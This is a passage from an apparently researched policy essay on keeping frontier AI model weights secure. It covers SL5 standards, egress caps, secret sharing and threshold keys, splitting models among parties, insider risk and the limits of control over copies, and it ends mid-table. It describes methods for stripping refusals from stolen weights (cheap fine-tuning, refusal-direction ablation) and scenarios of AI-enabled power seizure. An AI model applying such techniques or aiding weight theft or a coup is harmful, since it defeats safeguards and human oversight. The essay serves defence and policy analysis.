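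That might be enough for some research teams, but not for a public service. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out about 4 terabytes a day, four times the size of the model, and a thief could hide the weights in a small part of that. In a 2025 talk on data-centre security, Thiergart listed as an unsolved question whether a company could keep serving its models at SL5 at all. The draft avoids this problem by focusing on a company close to automating its own AI research, which the authors expect to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If they are wrong, the company will have a strong reason to put the model somewhere with a faster connection.

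The cap deliberately allows anything too large for it to leave on an encrypted disk. A disk holding the whole model can therefore leave within the rules, and its safety then depends on who has the key. The hardware that enforces the cap also needs installing and maintaining, so the people who run the building could replace it.

The cap also doesn't protect a company's research methods. One gigabyte holds roughly a thousand books of plain text, so an insider could send out the idea behind a new training technique using far less than a day's allowance.

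### Is SL5 attainable?

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach and said that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic (2026) quoted both points in February when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The rewritten policy gives SL5 as an example of a requirement that one company might be unable to meet alone, and separates what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's published goals include "moonshot" research into unusual ways of securing information, but it describes these goals as targets, not firm commitments.

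Some people with security experience doubt that any amount of research will be enough. In the comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a LessWrong post, one reader argued that a company whose AI had made research ten times faster would quickly need SL5. The reader took this to mean an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. Another commenter, who had worked in formal security, replied that no measures would achieve this against one of a state's highest priorities, "short of just not creating the target". The first reader clarified that the standard meant a state's top few cyber operations in a year, which is a smaller threat. The second commenter still thought it unreasonable to expect anybody to protect a file in use for two years.

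The sceptic's second argument was that companies would never adopt the measures. In the sceptic's experience, organisations that asked for high assurance refused to do what it required, then put in something much weaker and called it equivalent. Full isolation would more or less shut an AI company down, and a less careful company would take its place. The sceptic therefore preferred to prepare for the aftermath of a theft, but had little hope that companies would do that either, since they would first have to admit that their defences would probably fail.

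Thiergart makes a more limited claim than the one the sceptic attacked. She called SL5 "really, really hard", said that it would need companies and governments to work together, and thought the effort was about three years late. She also said that no system could contain a superhuman AI indefinitely. She hopes to buy time and make attacks much more expensive. The task force promises an option that companies could take up. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to give the United States that option in case it becomes strategically important.

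The cap gives the task force a better answer than the sceptic allowed for on the narrow question of keeping a file for two years. Two years is 730 days, so a one-terabyte model needs a cap below about 1.4 gigabytes a day, or about 140 megabytes if the thief can compress it tenfold. Engineers know how to build a connection that slow. But the calculation covers only data leaving through that connection, and an attacker with years and $1 billion would look for another way out, perhaps by recruiting a custodian, taking a disk or tampering with a chip before delivery. The sceptic cited experience but didn't estimate how often such efforts succeed, and the task force hasn't published an estimate either.

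The argument about adoption is harder to answer, and parts of the draft support it. A company would have to build special facilities, give up free experimentation near its best models and perhaps stop selling access to them, while its competitors did not. Thiergart said that few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, and that the strict compartments of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. The draft's acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, which suggests that the companies take it seriously. But the task force says that the people named do not necessarily endorse the contents, and neither company has committed to reaching SL5 by a particular date.

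An option to move to SL5 within six months also leaves the decision with the company's leaders. They might use it if they fear a foreign state, since they would lose their lead if the weights were stolen. They have no similar reason to seal the weights from themselves, and anyone with access could make a copy during those six months. The draft has a related problem with governments. Thiergart and colleagues think that private background checks may be too weak against a capable state, and that official vetting and government-grade encryption equipment may be needed. Both measures would make the weights harder for a foreign service to steal, but they would also give the company's own government more influence over who works in the building and what equipment is installed there. That government may be the party that a custody-based check has to restrain.

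## Can the power to unlock the weights be divided among several parties?

If neither a company nor its government should be able to unlock the weights alone, each can hold part of the key. The weights stay encrypted until enough key-holders agree to release them. The key is tiny compared with the model, so it is much easier to divide, and cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979.

### Secret sharing

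*How to Share a Secret* (Adi Shamir, 1979) describes a way to divide a key among five holders so that any three can recover it. The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. The key is the height at which the parabola crosses the vertical axis, and a dealer gives each holder one other point on the curve. Any three holders can then work out the parabola and find the key. This is safer than cutting the key into five pieces, because each piece would reveal part of the key and losing one would make the weights unreadable.

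Suppose the secret is 42. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, say 10 and 3, and computes

f(x) = 42 + 10x + 3x²

for x = 1 to 5, keeping only the remainder after division by 101, a prime number. The five holders receive 55, 74, 99, 29 and 66. Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret like this:

3 × 55 − 3 × 74 + 99 = 42

Holders 3, 4 and 5 use different multipliers and get the same answer:

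10 × 99 − 15 × 29 + 6 × 66 = 951, which leaves 42 after division by 101

The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public.

Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. Holders 1 and 2 can work out that the third share equals the secret plus 57, but they don't know the third share, and every secret from 0 to 100 matches exactly one possible value of it. A real 32-byte key works the same way, with numbers up to 78 digits long.

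Holders can also refresh their shares without changing the secret. Each adds to their share a point from a new random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at zero. A thief who stole two shares before a refresh and one after it could not combine them to recover the secret.

Secret sharing protects the key only while nobody is using it. The dealer who splits the key sees all of it at the start, and so does the machine that later combines the shares. Whoever controls that machine can keep the key after one legitimate use and then unlock the weights without the shareholders.

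### Threshold keys

With a threshold key, the holders use the key together without ever assembling it. Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel described such a system in 1989, and later cryptographers removed the need for a dealer to create the key and distribute the shares. In their scheme, each holder makes a random parabola, keeps one point on it and sends a different point to each of the other holders. Each holder then adds up the points it has, and the totals lie on a new parabola that nobody has seen. The secret key, s, is the value where that parabola crosses the vertical axis.

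To unlock something, each holder takes a number C that came with the encrypted file and raises it to the power of their own share, sᵢ. All this arithmetic uses remainders, as before. If holders 1, 2 and 3 send in the results D₁, D₂ and D₃, anyone can combine them:

D₁³ × D₂⁻³ × D₃ = C^(3s₁ − 3s₂ + s₃) = Cˢ

This is the sum from the first example, moved into the exponent. Cˢ opens this one file, and if the numbers are well chosen, no ordinary computer could recover s from Cˢ.

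But the file that Cˢ opens contains the key to the weights, and some machine has to receive that key and decrypt the weights. If that machine is an ordinary server, its administrator could copy both the key and the weights. Each holder should therefore check a hardware enclave's signed statement of what it is running, then send its result in a form that only that enclave can read. If all five holders rely on one key service to do this check, whoever operates that service can deceive all of them.

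ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, has required a quorum to use its master signing key since 2010. The key is stored in hardware security modules at two American sites. To activate the modules, staff at each site normally need at least three of seven outside volunteers, who travel there with keys to the safe-deposit boxes that hold the necessary smart cards. In April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped travel, some volunteers posted their box keys to the staff, who carried out the procedure while the volunteers watched online. There was good reason for this and the system kept working, but the staff temporarily held keys that the outsiders were supposed to hold.

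### Running, moving and changing

A company that has sealed its weights still needs to run the model, move it to new sites and update the software that handles it. Each of these tasks should have its own key. If one key covered everything, the parties holding it could not approve a day's use without also providing the means to move the model off-site.

Servers restart too often for the holders to vote each time. They could instead sign a permit that lets listed machines run the model for a week, and refuse to renew it if they object. They would also want to know that the machines are running the model they approved. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights.

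Moving the model means encrypting it for another site's machines or putting it on a disk. Moves should be rare, so the rules can require more holders to approve them, and each holder can inspect the destination first. After a move, the holders depend on whatever protects the new site.

Changing the software is the most dangerous act the holders could approve. They would sign the hash of each program allowed to access the weights, and a program that wrote the weights out in plaintext would in effect move them without approval. Software changes are also the hardest requests to judge, because the holders must read the code or trust somebody who has. They could employ separate reviewers and build each program from its source code themselves to confirm that it matches the hash. A company that wanted thirty changes a week would put them under pressure to sign without reading the code.

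| Act | Holders who must agree | How often | What one bad approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model on listed machines | 2 of 5 | Weekly | A week of misuse |
| Moving the model to another site | 4 of 5 | A few times a year | A copy under someone else's control |
| Changing the software | 4 of 5 | Many times a month | Plaintext weights for whoever wrote the program |

These thresholds and frequencies are invented for illustration. Permission to run the model also doesn't control what people ask it, so a chief executive with ordinary access could misuse a properly unlocked model all week. The holders can limit such misuse only through the software they approve, for example by requiring a version that refuses certain requests and logs the rest.

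### How much protection does a quorum add?

If each of n holders is corruptible with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them are corrupt is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. With five holders, a threshold of three and p = 10 per cent, this comes to 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.9 per cent. A single key-holder would fail 10 per cent of the time, so the division looks like a great improvement.

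Now suppose that one administrator can also reach the plaintext weights without any key, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of this administrator being corrupt. The chance that somebody gets the weights becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0086) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 5.8 per cent

A perfect quorum would reduce this only to 5 per cent, whereas halving the administrator's probability would reduce it to 3.3 per cent. A company that already has a reasonable quorum gains more by closing the routes around it than by improving the quorum.

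| Holders who must agree | Enough holders are corrupt | Same, with the administrator | Too few holders available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 19% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |

The last column assumes that each holder is unreachable 10 per cent of the time. Requiring four of the five holders instead of three makes a conspiracy almost twenty times less likely. But with the administrator in place, it lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point, and the model would be stuck about nine times as often.

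The calculation also assumes that the holders are independent, and five employees of one company are not. If there is a 2 per cent chance that something corrupts all of them together, such as an order from their employer, the failure rate of the three-of-five quorum rises from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent. A better set of holders might include the company, a court, a legislature's auditor, a regulator and an allied government, because nobody can easily dismiss or threaten three of them at once. However, they would be slower to reach, and some would need to hire engineers to understand what they were signing.

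### Splitting the model itself

Each party could also hold a part of the model that is useless alone, so that no machine ever has all the weights. The simplest way is to split the model between layers, the successive stages of its calculations. With three parties and 60 layers, each party would hold 20 layers and pass its results to the next.

The results for each token take up only tens of kilobytes, so they don't need a fast connection. The delay matters more, because every new token has to go through all three parties. If they are in separate buildings and each hop takes 10 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes 15 seconds longer. Any party can also stop the model by switching off its own machines.

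If three parties each hold a third of the layers, none of them can run the model alone. But when they run it together, the first party can record what goes into the second party's layers, and the third can record what comes out. By pooling these records, the two can train a replacement for the second party's layers, which should be easier than imitating the whole model from its final answers.

A thief might also collect the parts one at a time. The parties can make that harder by changing how their parts fit together. Where one party's layers end in a matrix of weights W₁ and the next party's begin with W₂, the two can agree on a random invertible matrix M and use the fact that

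W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)

The first party stores MW₁ and the second stores W₂M⁻¹. The model gives the same answers, apart from small rounding errors, but a part stolen before the change won't work with one stolen after it. The parties can repeat this every day, much as key-holders refresh their shares.

It is also possible to split every weight. A weight of 0.7 might become 5.2 for one party and −4.5 for another, so that each has a file of random-looking numbers at least as large as the original. The parties can multiply their own numbers by the model's intermediate values and add the results. But if they can see those values, the split fails quickly. A layer with a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix W turns inputs X into outputs Y = WX, so 10,000 independent inputs and their outputs are enough to solve

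W = YX⁻¹

The parties must split the intermediate values as well as the weights, and then they have to exchange messages at nearly every step. PUMA, a three-party system that Ye Dong and colleagues described in 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model.

Cheng (2025), in *OML*, a talk on distributing models, proposed a less demanding design in which the owner keeps a small piece of "critical compute" and gives everyone the rest of the model. Nobody could get useful answers without that piece, and it might be small enough for several parties to run jointly. The idea began as a white paper for a start-up that wants to charge for models people run on their own machines, but custodians could use it too, and they could also keep the rest of the model secret.

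According to Cheng, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, takes about 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary calculation. If the protected piece did 1 per cent of the model's work, the whole model would take about eleven times as much computation to run. A smaller piece would add less, but it would also be easier to replace for someone who had the rest of the model.

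Cheng showed theoretically that someone who holds the public part of a model and can ask unlimited authorised questions eventually has enough information to rebuild the model's behaviour, however well the owner protects the missing piece. Cheng concluded that owners must limit the number of answers, and that the limit depends on how complex the model is and how exact an imitation they can tolerate. A quorum could set that limit, but a company that serves millions of customers could hardly keep to it.

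### Whom does the division bind?

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorised people for sensitive operations on the most capable models. At least one must be a custodian at the highest of five personnel levels. Custodians and people who know them go through interviews. The company screens custodians again every 13 months and restricts what they can do after they leave. The US government guidance behind the standard recommends rotating such duties so that the same two people don't have time to conspire.

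These rules should work well against an employee acting alone. But the company decides which operations need two people and which models the standard covers. It also employs the custodian, and a chief executive who can dismiss one custodian can probably appoint a more compliant one. The draft lets a company enforce the rule either by splitting cryptographic secrets or by using workflow software that waits for a second person's approval. An administrator can alter the workflow, but a properly divided key has no setting that removes the need for a second person.

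The company's own chief security officer or site manager may also certify that its buildings meet the draft's rules. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An outside accreditor would strengthen the check on executives, but a government accreditor would, like official vetting, give that government some influence over the site.

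The laboratories' policies deal with insiders unevenly. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to grant only temporary access to weights, and only with several people's approval. In May 2025 it listed two-party authorisation among the measures of its ASL-3 standard, the protections it applies to models that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons.

That month Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the people ASL-3 must stop. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the company's definition of a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or can request it for a limited time. This definition covers nearly everyone a custody-based check has to restrain. Read literally, it may also cover cloud-company staff who can physically reach the machines.

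Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the exclusion. The company was worried about weapons that large numbers of users might build without safeguards in place, and reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model would add little to that risk. This reasoning makes sense for weapons that amateurs might make, but not for a seizure of power, for which one insider with a copy may be enough.

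The current version of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, goes further. If AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict even the insiders with the most access, "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. If Anthropic reaches that threshold with a clear lead over its competitors, it does promise to delay development until it has a strong argument along those lines, but only while the lead lasts.

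Anthropic's plan relies more on watching insiders than on dividing power among them. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. None of its published goals concerns divided keys, although it withholds some of the text for security reasons.

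OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to storage containing its weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company's leadership made the final decisions about dangerous models, and the board could reverse them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 used RAND's scale of security levels, recommending roughly Level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research and Level 4 for one that can fully automate it. RAND's Level 3 includes having a senior executive help approve copies of the weights. All these arrangements put more than one person between an ordinary engineer and the weights, but they leave much of the authority over the weights with the company's leaders.

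Forethought asks for security that holds against senior executives, but concedes that a powerful leader might remove many protections on the way to seizing power. It expects some protections, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, to last because no leader can remove them alone. It also thinks leaders may consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity. If a chief executive needed months to replace three outside key-holders, others would have time to notice.

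### Who could undo it?

Whoever writes the release policy could undo the division without access to any key. The policy tells the enclaves which programs to accept and how many holders must sign, so an editor could reduce the threshold from three to one. The designers can prevent that by making the enclaves reject any new policy that lacks the quorum's signature, and they need the same rule for replacing a holder. But somebody at the company writes the first version, so the holders have to inspect it before they accept their shares. Company rules usually have several authors. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy propose changes to that policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that helps choose the board.

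The chip maker has a more direct route to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to accept only firmware, their lowest-level software, that the chip maker has signed. All the other protections depend on this firmware, including memory isolation and the signed statements that the holders rely on. Someone with the chip maker's signing key could therefore release firmware that exposes the weights once the holders unlock them.

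A government might also try to force the manufacturer to sign firmware. In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a locked iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case in March after finding another way in. Chips could require the quorum's signature on new firmware as well as the maker's, but that wouldn't reveal a weakness built into the chip at the factory. For network links between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices from different companies, one after the other, to reduce dependence on any one supplier. Using chips from two makers can't protect plaintext weights in the same way, because either chip could leak whatever it holds.

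Anyone who held the weights before the company sealed them doesn't need to undo anything. Suppose that thirty people could read the plaintext file, a number within the "low tens" that some of RAND's experts recommended, and that each had a 1 per cent chance of having kept a copy. The chance that at least one copy exists is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 per cent

and no choice of key-holders will reduce it. The company can ask the thirty to sign statements and search their machines, but Linwei Ding signed such a statement at Google while he still had the files.

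The company can make old copies less valuable by continuing to train the model after sealing it. A copy made before the seal would be weaker and would fall further behind each month. But if the company seals only the finished model, a copy made the evening before is just as good as the original. To avoid this, the company would have to appoint its key-holders and get their approval for the training software before it saved the first checkpoint, weeks or months before anyone knew whether the model would be worth guarding.

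## What can the holder of one unauthorised copy do?

No arrangement of keys constrains someone who copied the weights before the company sealed them. On the strongest view, that one copy completely and permanently ends the custodian's power to refuse, because its holder can run the model without asking, train away its safeguards and pass on further copies.

Most of this holds up, but it leaves out access to chips, the passage of time and what everyone else has in the meantime. A thief and the head of an AI laboratory could have the same file but very different abilities to use it.

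### Nobody can take a copy back

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link on 4chan to a download of the whole family. The download used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, which made the files a little harder to find.

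People found uses for the leaked weights within days. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest model on an Apple laptop. Three days later researchers at Stanford University published a method that anyone with the weights could follow to turn the same model into a chatbot. The researchers had spent less than $600 doing so.

In July, about five months after the leak, Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leaked files are still in circulation, but few people have had a reason to want them since.

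A thief can also deliberately make full recovery unlikely by hiding more copies. If investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding any one hidden copy, they have only about a 12 per cent chance of finding all of twenty (0.9²⁰), and twenty portable drives fit in a backpack.

### Removing the safeguards

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and Thiergart is right that whoever has the weights can undo this training. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid it in the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with a short round of further training, using one chip and less than $200. The model then refused about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in their tests, and its general ability barely changed.

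Andy Arditi and colleagues described a method in 2024 that needs no training. They gave a model harmful and harmless requests, recorded the numbers inside it, and took the average difference between the two sets. This gave a single direction, r, which they scaled to a length of one. They then removed that component from every internal state x:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

The model then rarely refused. The method worked on 13 openly available chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. A holder can build the change permanently into the weights.

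Companies can make some knowledge harder to get from a stolen copy by leaving it out of the training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training meant to teach them the missing material. Such filtering is a real obstacle for someone who wants to use a stolen copy to make a pathogen. It would do little against someone planning to seize a government, who would mostly want help with programming, planning and persuasion, which no company could leave out and still have a product to sell.

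### A model beyond its developer's reach

Two authorised deployments in the United States show that a developer has little control over a copy of its model once the weights are on someone else's machines.

OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that serves scientists from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. The reporter, Joshua Keating, visited in January 2026 and did not say who told him about the delivery, so this description comes from one second-hand account. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025)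 confirmed in August that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network.

*The classified frontier*, a commentary from the newsletter *Exponential View*, says the briefcases were used because nobody can download a model onto an isolated classified system. But Keating dates the move to August, three months after the delivery, so caution about a valuable file may be part of the explanation. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI would have no way to remotely monitor what people ask the model there, or to stop it.

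The other deployment ended in court, where both sides had to state what the developer could and could not do. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, later through a version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He threatened either to exclude Anthropic or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February he announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

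The department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic replied that it did not have this power. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court in March that the company "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working", as *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports. In April the company told an appeals court that it had no visibility into a deployed model and no kill switch, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

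The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats Anthropic's account as undisputed. Once Claude is on the department's systems, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software that produces them cannot intervene. Only the contract barred the two forbidden uses, because Anthropic had no technical means of preventing them. Anthropic also cannot quietly update the model, since any change means training a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

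Anthropic had an interest in denying that it had control. But the government had the model on its own systems and strong reason to look for a back door, and it produced no evidence of one. By August it had backed away from the claim. The court ruled for Anthropic on most counts and found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way under a different law, upholding a parallel designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought the training itself could constrain operations, even if Anthropic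 had no access afterwards.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. The California order seems to describe the same episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse, writing in late November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected the court to do so.

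The judges disagreed about the law, but in both rulings they accepted that Anthropic could not intervene in a deployed copy. It could influence the copy's behaviour only through earlier training, which might include a tendency to refuse some requests. An unauthorised copy would have the same tendency, and its holder could remove it for a few hundred dollars. Hegseth objected to Anthropic having the power that a custodian needs, but Anthropic did not have that power over the models it had already delivered. It could refuse to supply the next one, subject to the 1950 law.

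### The chips needed to run a copy

OpenAI delivered a file to Los Alamos, and the laboratory already had the machine. Most thieves would have to find one.

A running model needs memory for its weights and for its notes on each piece of work in progress. How large the notes are depends on the design. DeepSeek's V3 model stores about 70 kilobytes for each token it has read or written. If a one-terabyte model did the same, and 100 agents were each working with 100,000 tokens of text, the total would be

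1 TB + 100 × 100,000 × 70 KB = 1.7 TB

NVIDIA's B300, a recent AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory. Four would hold the weights but little else. Companies usually buy them in servers of eight, with about 2.3 terabytes in total, so one server could hold the weights and the notes of all 100 agents.

One server could probably also generate text fast enough for a hundred agents, which would need 5,000 tokens a second if each wrote 50. DeepSeek disclosed that over one day in February 2025 it used an average of 227 servers, each with eight older NVIDIA chips, to produce 168 billion tokens, or about 8,600 a second from each server. A thief's server might be slower, because DeepSeek's model was smaller than a terabyte and its engineers had tuned hundreds of servers to work together, which a thief might not manage. On the other hand, a thief might have newer chips.

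The table shows how the requirements grow with 100 agents per server. It assumes round figures of 14 kilowatts and half a million dollars per server, and leaves out cooling and buildings.

| Agents at work | Servers | AI chips | Power | Cost of the servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 8 | 14 kW | $500,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 800 | 1.4 MW | $50 million |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 80,000 | 140 MW | $5 billion |

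Someone who wants only a few answers needs much less hardware. In January 2025 the engineer Matthew Carrigan described a $6,000 computer with no AI chip that ran DeepSeek's full R1 model from ordinary memory at six to eight tokens a second. That is about reading speed, which is fast enough for someone seeking help with a weapon.

A rich criminal or a small state could reach the middle of the table, since chips can be rented as well as bought. At $5 per chip an hour, 800 chips would cost about $2.9 million a month. The cloud company could refuse to rent them, but it would have to know what the customer was running, and the chips look much the same whether they are running a stolen model or one that the customer downloaded legally.

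Forethought's scenarios for a seizure of power involve millions of copies. Few organisations have 10,000 suitable servers, and that many are hard to hide because they fill large buildings and draw as much electricity as a town. Even Venado would be far too small to run millions of copies. It has some 3,480 superchips, according to Vox, and about 2,560 of them include an AI chip. Each AI chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so the whole machine could hold about 200 copies of a one-terabyte model.

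Once someone has an unauthorised copy, a custodian can no longer withhold the weights from them, but it may still be possible to withhold the chips needed to run them. Unlike weights, chips are rivalrous. A government can count them, cut off their power or take them away. How useful that is depends on who owns the chips, and the person with the most is often the one the custodian was supposed to check.

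### How fast a copy ages

A stolen model keeps working, but it stays as good as it was when it was copied, while the laboratory goes on training. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in a widely used public ranking. Leads have since tended to be shorter. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and its successor, GPT-5, on 7 August. Three weeks later, Los Alamos announced that it was running OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but the model on its Venado supercomputer was already a generation behind.

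The best models that anyone can download are only months behind the best models overall. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. Most of the strongest Chinese models are open. The two estimates compare different groups of models, but both suggest that if someone steals the best model in January, a model about as good will be available to download before the end of the year.

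How far the copy has fallen behind newer models matters a great deal if the danger comes from being ahead. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is most useful to an attacker before defenders have a similar one and repair the flaws. Age matters much less if the danger comes from what the model can do in absolute terms, since instructions for making a pathogen still work after a better model comes out. Hegseth wanted Anthropic's services for up to six more months while the Pentagon found a replacement, which suggests that an older copy can still be worth having.

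The holder also lacks the staff who built the model, and who fix faults, write the software that serves it and adapt it to new tasks. Free software now does much of the serving, and a capable enough model could do a good part of the staff's other work. In the extreme case, the model could carry out AI research and improve itself, so the copy would no longer be frozen.

Even then, the laboratory has the same model and can use it for the same research. If both sides have equally good researchers, the one with 10,000 servers can run far more experiments than the one with ten. A self-improving copy might therefore get better every month and still fall further behind the laboratory's version. This is somewhat reassuring if a thief has the copy, but if the laboratory itself is the danger, its advantage in computing power makes it harder for anyone else to keep up.

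### The others still have the model

The owner of a copied model still has it, unlike the owner of a stolen warhead. The owner can study the model to learn what the thief's copy can do, look for the flaws the thief will find, and run more copies of it than the thief can. If several parties already had the model, the thief joins them rather than gaining an advantage over everyone.

Forethought treats exclusive access to the most capable AI systems as a route to a coup, and recommends that several independent parties be able to use them. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* considers what such parties might do. It argues that AI companies are badly placed to police what governments do with their models, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. The dispute over Claude Gov supports this argument.

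Legislatures and courts could do more of the policing, but they often lack the access and the skill. Forethought wants them to use AI much more. It also wants governments to log their own use of AI, with software that flags suspicious activity to an oversight body. If a government runs its own AI project, Forethought suggests guaranteeing in advance that others will have access. It also reports that an American executive order will give parts of the government privileged use of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. That is short compared with a seven-month lead, but a coup can take less than 30 days.

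Anthropic tried a limited form of shared access in April 2026. It judged its model Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, too dangerous to release, but gave selected companies access so that they could repair their systems first. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post, calls this sensible but points out that one private company was deciding who could defend themselves. One commenter thought the arrangement would become less stable the longer it lasted, and could end in only three ways. Someone who had or wanted power would take control of the model, its owners would try to take power themselves, or others would get something as good. Equal access would deliberately bring about the third outcome before anyone had time to attempt the other two.

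Giving the weights to more parties makes a leak more likely, as does storing them at more sites. A leak matters less to the balance of power when five parties already have the model. But it matters just as much if the thief wants to make a pathogen, because even well-equipped courts can't take back the instructions. Whether to share the weights therefore depends on whether concentrated power or misuse by a thief is the worse danger for a given model, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

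The parties could avoid most of the added risk by using the model through accounts on the developer's servers, but the developer could then close those accounts. The company's chief executive, or a president who had taken over the company, could at any time cut off a supreme court that relied on such an account. The Pentagon had its copy installed on its own systems and still thought the developer had too much influence. An independent party that took the danger of a coup seriously would probably also want its own installed copy, with the weights sealed in hardware it controlled, and would have to accept some risk of leaks.

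Having the same weights also doesn't give two parties equal power. Suppose a legislature has ten servers and the company it oversees has 10,000. With the same model, the legislature can run 1,000 agents and the company a million. Checking work may take less compute than doing it, which helps somewhat. DeepSeek reported that its servers read about five times as many tokens per second as they wrote, partly because they could reuse earlier work. At that ratio, reading everything the company's agents wrote would take 2,000 servers, and reading a random one per cent would take 20. A legislature could afford 20 servers, but the check works only if the company hands over accurate logs.

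A large advantage in numbers is harder to counter in a fight. If a million agents are searching the army's computers for a way in, a thousand equally skilled defenders may not find the flaws in time, and whoever moves first may win before the others respond. Equal access works best as a check when the parties already have their own chips before a crisis, in buildings that the company and the executive do not control.

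### Three holders

A cloud operator, the head of an AI laboratory and a thief with one server could do different things with the same one-terabyte file. The numbers of agents below are illustrative and assume that the operator has 5,000 suitable servers and the laboratory has 10,000.

| | Thief | Cloud operator | Laboratory head |
|---|---|---|---|
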